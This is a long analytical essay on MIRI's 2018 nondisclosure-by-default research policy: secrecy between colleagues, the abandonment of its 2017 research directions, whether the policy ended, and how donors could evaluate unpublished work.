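Because the rule served its stated purpose so badly, Taylor inferred that it had another, such as controlling people by isolating them from each other. She acknowledged that this motive might be collective, with people copying one another and nobody in particular benefiting, and told Soares she was not accusing him of intentional coercion. But a bad rule is weak evidence of a hidden motive. Soares's account includes a more ordinary explanation: a group gets stuck on a hypothetical case and adopts the most cautious answer so that it can stop arguing.

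### Defences of the rule

One commenter, who did not know how MIRI had applied its rules, pointed out that similar secrecy is normal in classified government work. People with security clearances may discuss classified material only with someone who needs to know it, in an approved place. They keep some projects secret from members of their own group, and they cannot admit that some projects exist.

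Taylor replied that many mainstream organizations had worked against their stated missions during the COVID pandemic, so their use of such secrecy was not a strong argument for it. Another commenter called this a weak reply, and it is, because a health agency can fail in a pandemic for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Her distinction between the two rules is a better answer. Most of the practices in the comparison restrict what people may say about a project's content, as does her alternative. Only the most extreme, such as denying that a project exists, resemble a ban on asking who has a secret.

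A second defence from the discussion is that limiting how many employees know an idea lowers the chance of a leak, even if all of them are trustworthy. Suppose each person who knows an idea has a 1% chance of letting it slip within a year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is then about 3% if three people know it and about 11% if twelve do. This is a good argument for keeping some ideas within a project, but it doesn't support hiding from Ana the fact that Carl has a project.

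Compartments could also make hiring easier. If all researchers share everything, each of them has to trust every new employee, but if an engineer will learn about only one project, perhaps only the people on it need to trust her. This may have mattered to MIRI, which was starting to hire engineers in 2017. The commenter who suggested it still thought openness between colleagues was probably better on balance. Someone else argued that an organization should have secrecy rules before it needs them, because it may be too late to introduce them once it knows it has a dangerous secret.

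Another commenter had the impression that many MIRI researchers preferred to say little because it was simpler. A researcher might suspect that the rules allowed her to say more, but find it tiring to keep track of exactly how much. Taylor answered that the rule was mandatory. A mandatory rule also silenced researchers who would have been happy to keep track, though her answer doesn't show that the others disliked it. Taylor's alternative is also simple, at least for someone who only has to say that her project is secret.

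### Secrets from the public and secrets from colleagues

The reasons Soares gave in 2018 for keeping research from the public are much weaker as reasons for keeping it from colleagues. MIRI's staff shared his fear of hastening AGI, so the main danger in telling them an idea was that they might pass it on. A LessWrong user, commenting on Taylor's account, argued that if people who understand the alignment problem are to get ahead of the rest of the world, they should be able to talk to one another without asking an authority for permission.

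A rule against discussing research would also bring back some of the inhibition that Soares wanted to remove, because a researcher with a strange new idea would again have to consider whom she could tell before working it out. Small closed groups can help people think, as MIRI's researchers reported after their closed retreats. According to Soares, researchers themselves asked for closed projects in 2017. But a group can keep its own discussions closed without stopping everyone else from asking about ordinary work.

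His remarks about concentration give internal secrecy a little more support, since a researcher might follow a half-formed intuition more freely if she did not have to defend it even to her colleagues.

Secrecy between colleagues also does more harm once an institute has stopped publishing. MIRI's researchers could expect less outside criticism, so they depended more on each other to find mistakes. If they could not discuss a project with colleagues outside it, only its members and the executive could find its flaws.

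To replace the researchers' conversations, Soares, as the executive, would also have had to understand every project well enough to notice which pairs of researchers could help each other, while running the institute. Twelve researchers form 66 pairs, and twenty form 190. He would probably have noticed two people working on the same problem. He could more easily have missed that a technique from one project solved a small difficulty in another, though a specialist might have recognized this at once.

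*a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the usual hope that a central research organization would be "open on the inside, closed to the outside", so that its researchers could share ideas while keeping dangerous ones from the public. According to the post, MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this respect. One reader of Taylor's account thought that MIRI's supporters should at least have known about the rule, and found it extreme to send people through an executive because the mere existence of a project was considered too dangerous to mention. Some later policies are more open about who knows a secret. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, written for an AI company that works on alignment, requires a list of the people who know each secret, and accepts the list as a minor security risk because people need it to coordinate.

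### A later team

The best-documented example of secrecy inside MIRI is the team that worked with Soares in 2022 and 2023, long after the rule Taylor described. Its members could talk freely to each other. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa explained that the whole project was a single "info bubble". Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the bubble, but could decide for themselves whether to share their own.

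This was hard to apply, because the purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thought. If a member used one of his abstract ideas to reach a new conclusion, it was unclear whose idea the conclusion was. Before telling anyone outside, the team would have needed a long conversation about which insights had come from which earlier ones. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. His experience supports the suggestion that people sometimes stay silent about things they are allowed to share because the rules are too complicated to follow.

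According to Kwa, Soares also would not tell the team most of his specific ideas about how minds work, because they were too close to insights about capabilities. He saw some benefit in sharing the ideas, but thought good researchers could do good work without his help, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed for the benefit to justify the risk.

While interviewing Kwa, Bird Concept compared secrecy at MIRI to a scene in the film *Oppenheimer*. General Groves wants each scientist on the atomic bomb project to know only one piece of it. The scientists object that they cannot think clearly without seeing the whole problem, and start holding seminars across teams. Groves gives in but limits who can attend. Bird Concept and Kwa had both heard similar complaints from past MIRI employees. Neither named the employees or gave a date, so the complaints are only weak evidence that MIRI divided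 up its research this way, and they don't show whether it did so under the 2018 policy.

Kwa thought his situation was different. Groves could divide the work because someone already knew roughly what the parts of a bomb were. MIRI's managers had no comparable parts to assign, and Kwa's team had to solve some piece of alignment almost from scratch, without the ideas Soares was holding back. Kwa thought it more likely that the project would have gone better if Soares had shared them all, but he was not sure.

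## Why did MIRI give up the research, and did it give up the secrecy?

MIRI gave up most of the research it had begun in 2017 because its leaders thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before AGI. They were not sure why it was slow. MIRI became much more open about its opinions from late 2021, but it appears never to have repealed the nondisclosure policy.

### Steady progress, few results

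When Soares announced the policy in November 2018, he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion about alignment to help the builders of AGI before they built it. The new work seemed to him to "give out its own guideposts" more than the older mathematics had. MIRI also expected its new engineers to speed up that work.

He admitted that MIRI had little to show yet. It had to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. He wrote that MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he didn't list any, so outsiders couldn't later check whether the programme had achieved them.

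In December 2019, MIRI told donors that the new research had been slower than expected. Soares still had "a sense of steady progress". He and his colleagues would be stuck on a difficulty for hours, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better. He felt less confused each week. He hoped this would lead to exciting results on the main obstacles in alignment, and expected to see some "reasonably soon". But he had expected such results earlier, and was disappointed by how much time he had spent sorting out his own confusion.

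Feeling less confused is a risky measure of progress, because a researcher working out the details of a mistaken theory may also feel less confused every week. Soares pointed out that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, although he would expect occasional bursts of rapid progress if MIRI was pushing in the right direction. He could therefore conclude little from one slow year. MIRI took the hopeful view and planned to keep hiring, with ten recruiting workshops in 2020, up from eight.

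### What "largely failed" meant

Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, announced that it was giving up the research in a review of the year published on 21 December 2020. MIRI had continued working on the 2017 research directions, but its senior staff had become more pessimistic about them. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

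This statement is about how two people should spend their time. Soares did not report that an experiment had refuted the theory or that anyone had found a fatal error in a proof. Many people at MIRI, including him, still had some hope for the theory and thought they might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in how they had done the research. In its newsletter, MIRI described the decision more mildly, saying it had made less concrete progress than it expected and was "scaling back" the work.

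The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. In March 2020 MIRI largely moved out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. They found they got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and changed course more often as a result. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 directions the biggest of these changes.

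### Bad execution, a hard problem or a wrong theory?

Soares could not tell whether MIRI had implemented its ideas badly, the domain was too difficult, or the theory was flawed. Other people could try the same ideas again if MIRI had implemented them badly, but a flawed theory would be a reason to drop them.

Suppose MIRI had a method for training the courier program so that engineers could say what each part did. The method works when the program has ten parts, but when it has a thousand, the engineers can no longer explain the program.

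If bad execution is to blame, the code or the experiment contains a mistake, and a second team working from the same written theory could build a thousand-part program and still explain it. If the problem is just very hard, the second team will get stuck too, and so will groups using quite different methods, though a good new idea may get any of them to two thousand parts. If the theory is wrong, careful engineers can build exactly what it describes and still end up with a program nobody understands. A mathematician might even prove that no program can both obey the theory's rules and predict prices accurately enough.

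When one team's program becomes unreadable, its engineers can't tell whether the program or the theory is at fault. Both may be, since a vague theory is hard to implement well. The best test would be for independent people to try again from the same starting point. MIRI's secrecy prevented outsiders from doing this, and an in-house attempt would have taken up a large share of its research team of about 20.

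A little public evidence suggests that execution was part of the trouble. MIRI had already blamed some of its slow progress in 2018 on the ordinary difficulties of software development. If moving to the countryside helped researchers learn from experiments faster, the earlier way of working had probably been slower than necessary. At the end of 2025, a MIRI employee who was asked about past projects said that, in general, a project has little chance unless someone with a clear and ambitious vision owns it, and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large or vague ones. The employee didn't say that the 2017 directions had lacked an owner, although those directions grew out of three people's separate ideas.

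The evidence that the problem was too hard is weaker. Nobody else seems to have published a transparent method that can replace gradient descent across a wide range of problems. But gradient descent works so well that few people have had a reason to look for a replacement, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that one is hard to find.

There is almost no public evidence about the theory, because MIRI never published it. Soares's remaining hope for it is slight evidence in its favour, but he helped devise it and may have found it hard to give up.

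### Why slowness was enough to stop

MIRI could decide that the work was too slow without knowing why. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline", the arrival of AGI, and that if work goes slowly enough, it is better to give up and look for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. By this reasoning, MIRI could be right to abandon a theory even if the theory was correct.

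Soares's own forecast illustrates the argument. In a statement that prefaces *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 online chat, he put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. A project that needed until 2070 would therefore have only about a 15% chance of finishing first. If its theory also had a 50% chance of being right, its overall chance of success would be about 7.5%.

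Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a new approach could finish by 2030, that there is an 80% chance AGI will come later, and that the new theory has only a 20% chance of being right. The new approach would have a 16% chance of succeeding. MIRI should switch to it even though it trusts the theory less.

But in December 2020 MIRI still had to find a new approach, and in this example the search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 47%. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen elsewhere. They said that losing hope in their own research had not improved their opinion of other people's, and that whatever they did next would probably not resemble approaches popular outside MIRI.

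The old project's chances depend on why it was slow. If the problem was bad execution, and better management would have let it finish by 2045, it might have had a 40% chance of finishing before AGI arrived. With the same 50% chance that the theory was right, its overall chance of success would rise to 20%, which is higher than the new approach's. MIRI was therefore sensible to let some of its staff try to rescue the work, although it noted that this took time away from the search for better plans.

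The programme's slow progress also counts against the claim that engineers could speed it up. MIRI told donors in 2019 that it had doubled its research team in two years, but it did not get the exciting results. Soares had given a possible reason in 2018. He wrote that naming the alignment problem precisely was probably "a serial challenge", because researchers can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. If three ideas each take a year to develop and each depends on the one before, thirty researchers may need almost as long as ten.

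MIRI continued to cite slow progress as its reason for giving up the research. In 2022 an employee wrote that MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly for Soares and Yudkowsky to think humanity's survival was likely to depend on it. The employee warned that neither of them had checked this description of their views.

### Staff and money

The update described three groups among the people who had worked on the 2017 directions, without naming anyone or giving numbers. Some were leaving MIRI because it was moving away from the work that particularly suited them. Others were trying to rescue the research, and the rest had turned to different experiments.

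MIRI considered hosting many different approaches, committing to one new approach after a period of exploration, or carrying some ideas from the 2017 directions into later work in another form. It hadn't chosen by 2022, when the same employee wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky felt discouraged and knew of no direction promising enough to become the institute's focus.

By then MIRI's hiring priorities had also changed. Four years earlier it had been appealing to software engineers to join, but now it mainly wanted people who could come up with promising new ideas, along with executives who could run large alignment projects almost independently. The employee advised other people to consider Redwood Research, a newer alignment group that was "much more hungry for engineers right now than we are".

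The year of the failure, 2020, was also MIRI's most expensive up to then. MIRI had projected spending $6.4 million to $7.4 million, with a best guess of $6.8 million. In December it expected the total to be slightly above $7.4 million, mainly because it had paid to relocate staff and protect them from COVID-19. It later reported that its annual spending between 2019 and 2024 was highest in 2020, at $7.7 million, when its team was largest, and lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million, after it had scaled back. These figures cover the whole institute and don't separate out the cost of the 2017 directions.

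### MIRI kept its older research

Some readers thought the update meant that MIRI was giving up agent foundations. One participant in an online discussion thought MIRI was abandoning its current approach to the subject. A MIRI employee replied that the organization was scaling back only the directions begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations and embedded agency.

The mistake was easy to make because Soares had described the new directions as closely connected to agent foundations, and MIRI mentioned in the update that it might commit to "an entirely new approach". The participant had also been using "agent foundations" broadly, for any attempt to understand the basis of agency, which would include the 2017 directions. But in the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year, and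 both belong to the older tradition.

After December 2020, MIRI continued some of the research it had begun in 2017. In a strategy update published in January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI had given "smaller-scale support" to both that research and agent foundations during 2021 and 2022. He did not say how many people this involved or when the last of the 2017 work stopped.

The misreading became more accurate over time. By 2022, Soares and Yudkowsky thought all of MIRI's research projects were too slow, so they weren't focusing on any of them. In 2024, MIRI turned to policy and its agent foundations team left. In July 2025, MIRI's *Research* web page said that alignment research at MIRI "and in the larger field had gone too slowly" and that it was now a fairly small part of MIRI's work.

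At the end of 2025, the employee who had offered lessons from past projects said, as a personal opinion, that "the research push of 2020/2021" was absolutely the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee described it as an ambitious project involving many people and based on a speculative idea that might have been amazing. The dates do not quite fit the 2017 directions, which MIRI had mostly given up by the end of 2020. The employee may have misremembered the dates or meant a later project.

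A bet that lost may still have been right, depending on the odds at the time. The employee added that MIRI's private estimates of whether its projects would work had been fairly accurate. MIRI published no such estimate for the 2017 directions, so outsiders cannot check this. Soares's public forecast in 2019 that exciting results would come reasonably soon was wrong.

### Did the policy end?

MIRI kept the policy after giving up the research. In its December 2020 update, MIRI described most of its other research as nondisclosed by default too, and released no technical details of the failed programme.

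The first big change came the following autumn, when MIRI began to publish long conversations about AI risk between its staff and other researchers. MIRI described the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". They made public Yudkowsky's opinion that the situation looked "incredibly grim". The chat from September 2021 was less open, since MIRI redacted parts of it and made the other participants anonymous by default.

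Publishing raw transcripts also spared MIRI the work of turning the discussions into papers, which was one of the burdens Soares had complained about in 2018. The last transcript, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), was a debate with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. MIRI then held an open session where anyone could ask several of the participants questions.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should work to improve its slim chances anyway. The date and tone left readers unsure how literally to take the post. One commenter later called it a fake strategy update, and another found it needlessly confusing but not dishonest. Yudkowsky was frank about how little hope he had, but he released no private research in the post and set no new rule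 about disclosure.

Later that year MIRI released a draft that Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about what a responsible AGI project would need. It had stayed private for five years because staff, though they wanted to publish it, repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they liked. They eventually released the original, with reminders of its age.

The employee who explained this in 2022 said that MIRI was making a general push to share its thinking. MIRI had become less sure how best to prevent a catastrophe, and more convinced that candid discussion among many people would help. Soares and Yudkowsky were also freer to write because they were no longer spending their time on alignment research. The employee even advised people with new research ideas to start by posting them on LessWrong.

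Several of the reasons Soares gave for the policy had therefore disappeared. In 2018 he had wanted MIRI's researchers to concentrate on finding insights and leave outreach to others. By 2022 the leaders had stopped looking for those insights, and outreach had become one of the most useful things they could do. But MIRI had not said it was less worried that its technical ideas might hasten AGI, and what it shared was mostly opinions, arguments and forecasts.

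At least one team, Soares's in 2022 and 2023, still kept its technical ideas secret, while MIRI was telling the public more than ever about its views. Nobody seems to have said whether the team's confidentiality rules came from the 2018 policy or whether Soares arranged them for that project.

In his January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon called for candid and honest communication and promised that MIRI would expand its research team, partly to explain its results better. He did not announce that researchers would now publish by default. MIRI seemed rather quiet over the next year, though probably not mainly because of secrecy. A member of its communications team, replying in December 2024 to the LessWrong question *What is MIRI currently doing*, wrote that the work of changing direction was much of the reason the year had looked quieter than 2023.

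People who knew MIRI well later spoke of the policy as over. One LessWrong commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, recalled a period of "about 4-5 years" in which research was confidential by default. Counting from November 2018, that period would have ended between late 2022 and late 2023. The commenter said they understood this period much less well than other periods of MIRI's history.

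The closest thing to a recent official statement is a MIRI employee's reply to a potential donor at the end of 2025. The donor wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, and believed MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards. The employee answered that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research years ago for that reason", but thought the donor was making a little too much of this. The employee said MIRI had other reasons for not publishing complete lists, such as wanting the freedom to try strange projects without justifying each one at length. The employee did not say whether research was still closed by default.

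As of 2026, MIRI does not seem to have announced an end to the policy. It may have lapsed without a decision to end it, since MIRI now does little of the research the policy was meant to protect. MIRI's newer governance team publishes papers and a draft international agreement, but this doesn't prove that the policy has ended, because the 2018 version allowed MIRI to release work when it expected a specific benefit for safety. A paper written to influence governments would easily qualify.

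Repealing the policy would not by itself release the older results, because someone at MIRI would still have to decide to publish them. It is hard to name a specific safety benefit of publishing an approach that MIRI has abandoned, except perhaps that it would save other people from trying the same thing.

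## Could anyone outside MIRI judge the work?

Soares predicted that the nondisclosure policy would make it harder for donors to tell whether MIRI's research deserved their money. Open Philanthropy, the largest of those donors, had found the research hard to judge even when MIRI published it.

### What Open Philanthropy knew

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI after a long review. For the review, MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results, all in agent foundations. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, two advisers to each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then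 met for a day to compare impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one thought very highly of a paper on machine-checked proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if people used deep learning to build transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a much larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

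Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge this research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others had. Dewey later put the chance that this kind of research would be very helpful at around 10%, which could still justify a grant if success were valuable enough.

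MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for. If so, outsiders could not judge the work from a published paper alone. The prediction also made MIRI's claims harder to test, because a bad review would then be little evidence against them.

During the 2016 review, logical induction was a confidential result that MIRI had not yet written up, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it. MIRI then published the paper, and a leading machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of the result. Mainly because of that review, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, raising its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but thought there was now a much better case that the work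 had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

From 2019, Open Philanthropy used a committee of its staff and outside advisers to decide how much to give MIRI. Members read and discussed material that each organization submitted, then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organizations. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If three members voted to give a group $1 million, $2 million and $9 million, the group would get $4 million, although two of the three thought it should get $2 million or less. One enthusiastic member could therefore have a large effect, and members didn't have to agree on why a group deserved support.

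| Grant | Amount | Period | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Review of five papers and results, along with MIRI's earlier contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive expert review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of committee votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of committee votes |

MIRI (2019) first announced the third grant as $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added to it that November. The table leaves out a separate $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave for a MIRI project to help programmers move into AI safety.

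In its December 2020 update, MIRI reported $4.38 million in support from Open Philanthropy that year. MIRI (2020) had explained in April that the new grant and the second half of the 2019 grant came to about $8.76 million, or $4.38 million a year for two years. The yearly amount was roughly 60% of the budget MIRI expected for each of 2020 and 2021, and almost nine times what Open Philanthropy had given in 2016.

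The published reasons for these grants became much shorter as the sums grew. In its note on the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. Those write-ups assessed agent foundations, but by then MIRI's largest focus was the 2017 directions. The committee may have seen some of the private research, since MIRI could choose what to submit, but Open Philanthropy published no assessment of it.

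Open Philanthropy wrote in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, that it felt it was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it ideally would. It also warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. A small donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did would therefore have been relying on a check that may never have taken place.

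So the policy did not cost MIRI its largest donor. It did mean that other donors could not learn much from that donor's decision.

### A donor who stopped giving

A writer who posts as Larks had reviewed AI safety research every year since 2016 to help people decide where to donate. He compared each group's output with its budget. He had given money to MIRI for many years because he considered its work groundbreaking and thought other groups were unlikely to do it.

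In his 2018 review he wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with a few exceptions such as *Embedded Agency*. He found this "very awkward to deal with". Donors who insisted on seeing the research might push MIRI into revealing something dangerous, but donors who paid anyone with an important-sounding secret would attract charlatans. He could also think of several bad reasons for a group to stay silent. It might have produced nothing worth publishing, its members might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something wrong and not want to get caught. A year later he added that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless work.

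In 2018, Larks decided that he could not donate to MIRI "in good faith" because it disclosed so little. Its large budget and reserves were a further reason. He published his decisions in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. He made the same decision in 2019. A listing on the EA Forum (2020) dates his next review to 21 December 2020, the day MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed. He presumably wrote most of the review without knowing this.

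One commenter on the 2019 review was much less worried that MIRI would abuse its secrecy. The commenter thought outsiders had not checked MIRI's research much more when it was open. Most academics took no interest, and the few who did engage with it, such as Christiano and the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, basically said they didn't see why it would work. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had checked logical induction and given MIRI a lot of money as a result. The commenter agreed and said this was a reason for MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years.

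The same commenter relied on MIRI's yearly reports so that they wouldn't be "unpleasantly blindsided" about five years later by news that MIRI had gradually realized its research was doomed. Larks gave these reports little weight, because he thought groups differed mainly in how optimistic or "salesy" they were about their own progress. In this case the reports were useful. MIRI admitted slow progress in 2019 and failure a year later, and a charity that depends on donations has little reason to invent bad news about itself. But a donor couldn't tell from the 2019 report whether MIRI had lost a few months or chosen the wrong approach.

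### Can donors ignore the secret part?

Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded, agreed with Larks that donors could fairly judge a group by its public output alone. She said this didn't rule out a group with a nondisclosure policy, because donors can still judge what it does publish.

For example, suppose one group spends $2 million a year and publishes ten useful papers, which is all its research. Another spends $6 million and publishes 36 equally useful papers, but keeps a large project secret. Even if the secret project is worthless, the second group produces six papers per million dollars and the first produces five. A donor who cares about average output should prefer the second group, and has even more reason to if the secret project might be valuable.

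Kosoy compared secret research to management overhead. Money spent on managers doesn't directly help anyone, but a charity with a lot of overhead may still do more good per dollar than one with very little.

Her argument is right about averages, but a donor also needs to know what new donations will fund. If the group with 36 papers would produce them anyway and plans to spend new donations on engineers for its secret project, the papers are little help in deciding whether to give. MIRI was in roughly this position in 2018 and 2019. It was raising money to hire more researchers, many of them engineers, while most of its published work came from a handful of people.

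According to Larks's 2019 review, MIRI spent $6 million that year, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, spent $2 million. If donors ignored MIRI's secret work, its public work would have had to be worth three times as much as the Center's to give the same value per dollar. A donor who cared enough about agent foundations could have believed that it was. Larks was impressed by the Berkeley group and planned to give to it instead.

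Public work could also go unreviewed. MIRI had called infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory, some of its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks left it out of his reviews for 2020 and 2021, and when a reader asked why, he accepted that it perhaps belonged there. He later wrote that the reviews had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work and that he had never been sure how many people they helped.

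### Shlegeris's gamble

Besides causing problems with money, secrecy kept MIRI from hearing scientific criticism. Shlegeris defended this tradeoff in his 2019 Q&A.

He worried very little about losing criticism from people who would not have engaged deeply with MIRI's research anyway. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and had spent nearly a decade explaining its reasoning in public. Karnofsky could hardly think of a case where a comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed his organization's views. He said most of the valuable criticism came from a few people who followed the work closely and knew a lot about it.

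Shlegeris thought MIRI's experience was similar. MIRI seemed to have gained very little from contact with academic decision theorists, perhaps because the two groups were interested in different questions. Even conversations with well-informed people with very different views, such as Christiano, had seldom changed MIRI's strategy, though they often changed individual researchers' minds, including his.

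He also argued that alignment was too young a field for outside criticism to be very reliable. Alignment researchers lacked the long experience that has taught physicists which kinds of arguments tend to be wrong. He therefore thought people with different intuitions should work separately for a while and hope that some of them would make progress that persuaded the rest.

Shlegeris accepted that engaging less with critics probably raised the chance that MIRI was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking.

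A field can benefit when its groups take such gambles. Suppose ten groups work on ten unrelated ideas, each with a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is about 40%. If critics persuaded all ten groups to adopt a single idea with a 10% chance of being right, each group would be more likely to be right, but the chance that any of them is right would fall to 10%.

However, groups can pursue different ideas while publishing their work, and ignore objections they find unconvincing, as physicists with rival theories do. Secrecy may protect a group from pressure to conform, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the ten groups is right. In Shlegeris's own account, the successful group has to persuade the others at some point.

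Shlegeris did see a drawback in losing outsiders who were willing to engage deeply. Christiano had made significant contributions to MIRI's research, and Shlegeris regretted having less access to his ideas. MIRI could have shared its private work with Christiano in confidence, but he worked at OpenAI, one of the laboratories trying to build AGI. Secrecy also makes such people harder to replace, because a stranger usually becomes a well-informed critic by reading a group's work for several years. Karnofsky's best critics could follow his organization closely because it published so much.

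### Should a group that ignores its critics keep secrets?

MIRI seldom changed its strategy. Its critics may have been wrong, or MIRI may have been bad at listening. Suppose outsiders raise 20 serious objections to a group's plans, and the group changes its plans once, in response to one of them. If that was the only sound objection, the group responded perfectly, but if ten were sound, it ignored nine good ones. So we can't tell from the number of changes whether the group would lose anything by hearing fewer objections.

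Shlegeris wrote that MIRI might be ignoring outsiders because it was "totally confused" about how to think about the problem. But he would be surprised if MIRI discovered this soon, since it hadn't so far. If MIRI was onto something, he reasoned, it should pursue its ideas wholeheartedly. He thought more public discussion was unlikely to change MIRI's beliefs much, so MIRI would lose little by making such discussion harder.

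But a group can also be partly right, with a promising theory and a badly designed experiment, and an outside engineer who knows nothing about its strategy might spot the mistake. When MIRI gave up the 2017 directions, Soares listed poor implementation as one possible cause. Evidence that critics rarely changed MIRI's overall strategy is a poor guide to whether they could have helped with implementation problems.

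At least one objection from well-informed critics also looks stronger now than it did then. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations would help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning. MIRI still went on to put much of its effort into an alternative to gradient descent, and deep learning has since advanced a great deal. This suggests that MIRI sometimes had good reasons to listen to its critics, though not necessarily to adopt their plans, which might have failed too.

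Even if a group ignores criticism, other people can use it. A donor can read an objection and give elsewhere, and a programmer can turn down a job. If MIRI was unlikely to correct itself, these people needed outside criticism more, because nobody else would stop a failing project. Shlegeris mostly considered what MIRI would gain from public discussion. His evidence that it would gain little supports secrecy from MIRI's point of view, but counts against it for people deciding whether to support MIRI.

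### How can a group prove that it has a secret?

In 2022, LessWrong users discussed the incentive problem that had troubled Larks. One complained that MIRI's researchers did not share their ideas because of the danger, so nobody could check their work, and "it looks like a lot of nothing from the outside". A commenter replied that the problem was awkward and had no easy answer. The commenter argued that people can lie about having private insights without being held to account if nobody can check them, but that nobody should have to publish a plausible step towards a world-ending machine to get paid.

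Suppose ten groups all claim to have made important progress that they can't reveal, and three of them are telling the truth. Because all ten make the same claim, it doesn't help a donor choose between them, and the chance that any one group is telling the truth is still 30%. Donors need evidence that a group that has made such progress can produce more easily than a dishonest or mistaken one.

The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had already provided such evidence by showing insight into alignment in his public writing and saying he intended to solve the problem. Effective altruists had then, in the commenter's view, more or less given him tenure, much as a university judges a professor's past work and then lets her choose her own research. A good record shows that a researcher was once capable of good work, but not that the current project is going well. The commenter added that people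 could fund a researcher without believing opinions or following instructions that depended on work he wouldn't share. So a donor could have supported MIRI without adopting its forecasts about AGI.

Another participant listed three ways to give people evidence of a secret without revealing it, one of which was to demonstrate what the secret makes possible. For MIRI, that would have meant showing that its engineers could understand a system they had built. An outsider could have secretly altered a trained program, for example so that it overcharged for parcels above 8 kg, and asked the engineers to find the change by inspecting the program's parts. If they succeeded in 19 out of 20 tests, donors would have good evidence that the engineers could understand the program, without learning how MIRI had built it. Donors still wouldn't know whether the method would work on a much larger program.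 A demonstration can also be dangerous, because it shows competitors that something is possible.

Another suggestion was to have a third party evaluate the idea in confidence. Larks had similarly suggested in 2018 that major donors could read the secret research and endorse it. MIRI and Open Philanthropy had already done this on a small scale when Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction before MIRI published it.

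The value of a confidential review depends on the reviewer. Suppose 30% of groups that claim to have secrets are telling the truth. If a reviewer approves 80% of the truthful groups and 20% of the others, an approved group has about a 63% chance of being truthful. If the reviewer is too sympathetic and approves half of the others, the chance is only about 41%. MIRI would have needed someone independent who knew the subject well, had weeks to spare and did not work for a laboratory that might use its ideas. Few people met all these conditions. But MIRI had about 20 researchers, so one or two extra readers would have added little risk of a leak, and a good reviewer could also have said whether the work was too dangerous to publish.

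The remaining suggestion was for MIRI to do public work that showed the same kind of skill as its secret work was supposed to involve. *Logical Induction* was good evidence that MIRI employed people who could do original mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it could build practical software on entirely new foundations, which the 2017 directions required. MIRI could have published a smaller, harmless engineering project, such as a transparent program for a narrow task. Donors would then have seen how well its engineers worked, though not whether the main project was succeeding.

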